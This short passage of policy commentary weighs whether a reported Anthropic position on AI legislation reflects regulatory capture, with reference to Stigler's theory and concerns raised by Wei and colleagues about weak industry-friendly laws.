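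If that report is accurate, it is the best evidence that Anthropic prioritizes limiting government power over getting a law quickly. Those limits protect its business, but they would also protect every other developer from a hostile administration, including smaller ones that can't afford a long lawsuit. Stigler's theory doesn't explain this well, since the company would gain no advantage over its rivals. Wei and colleagues' experts worried about something closer to this case, a law that suits the whole industry because it is weak.
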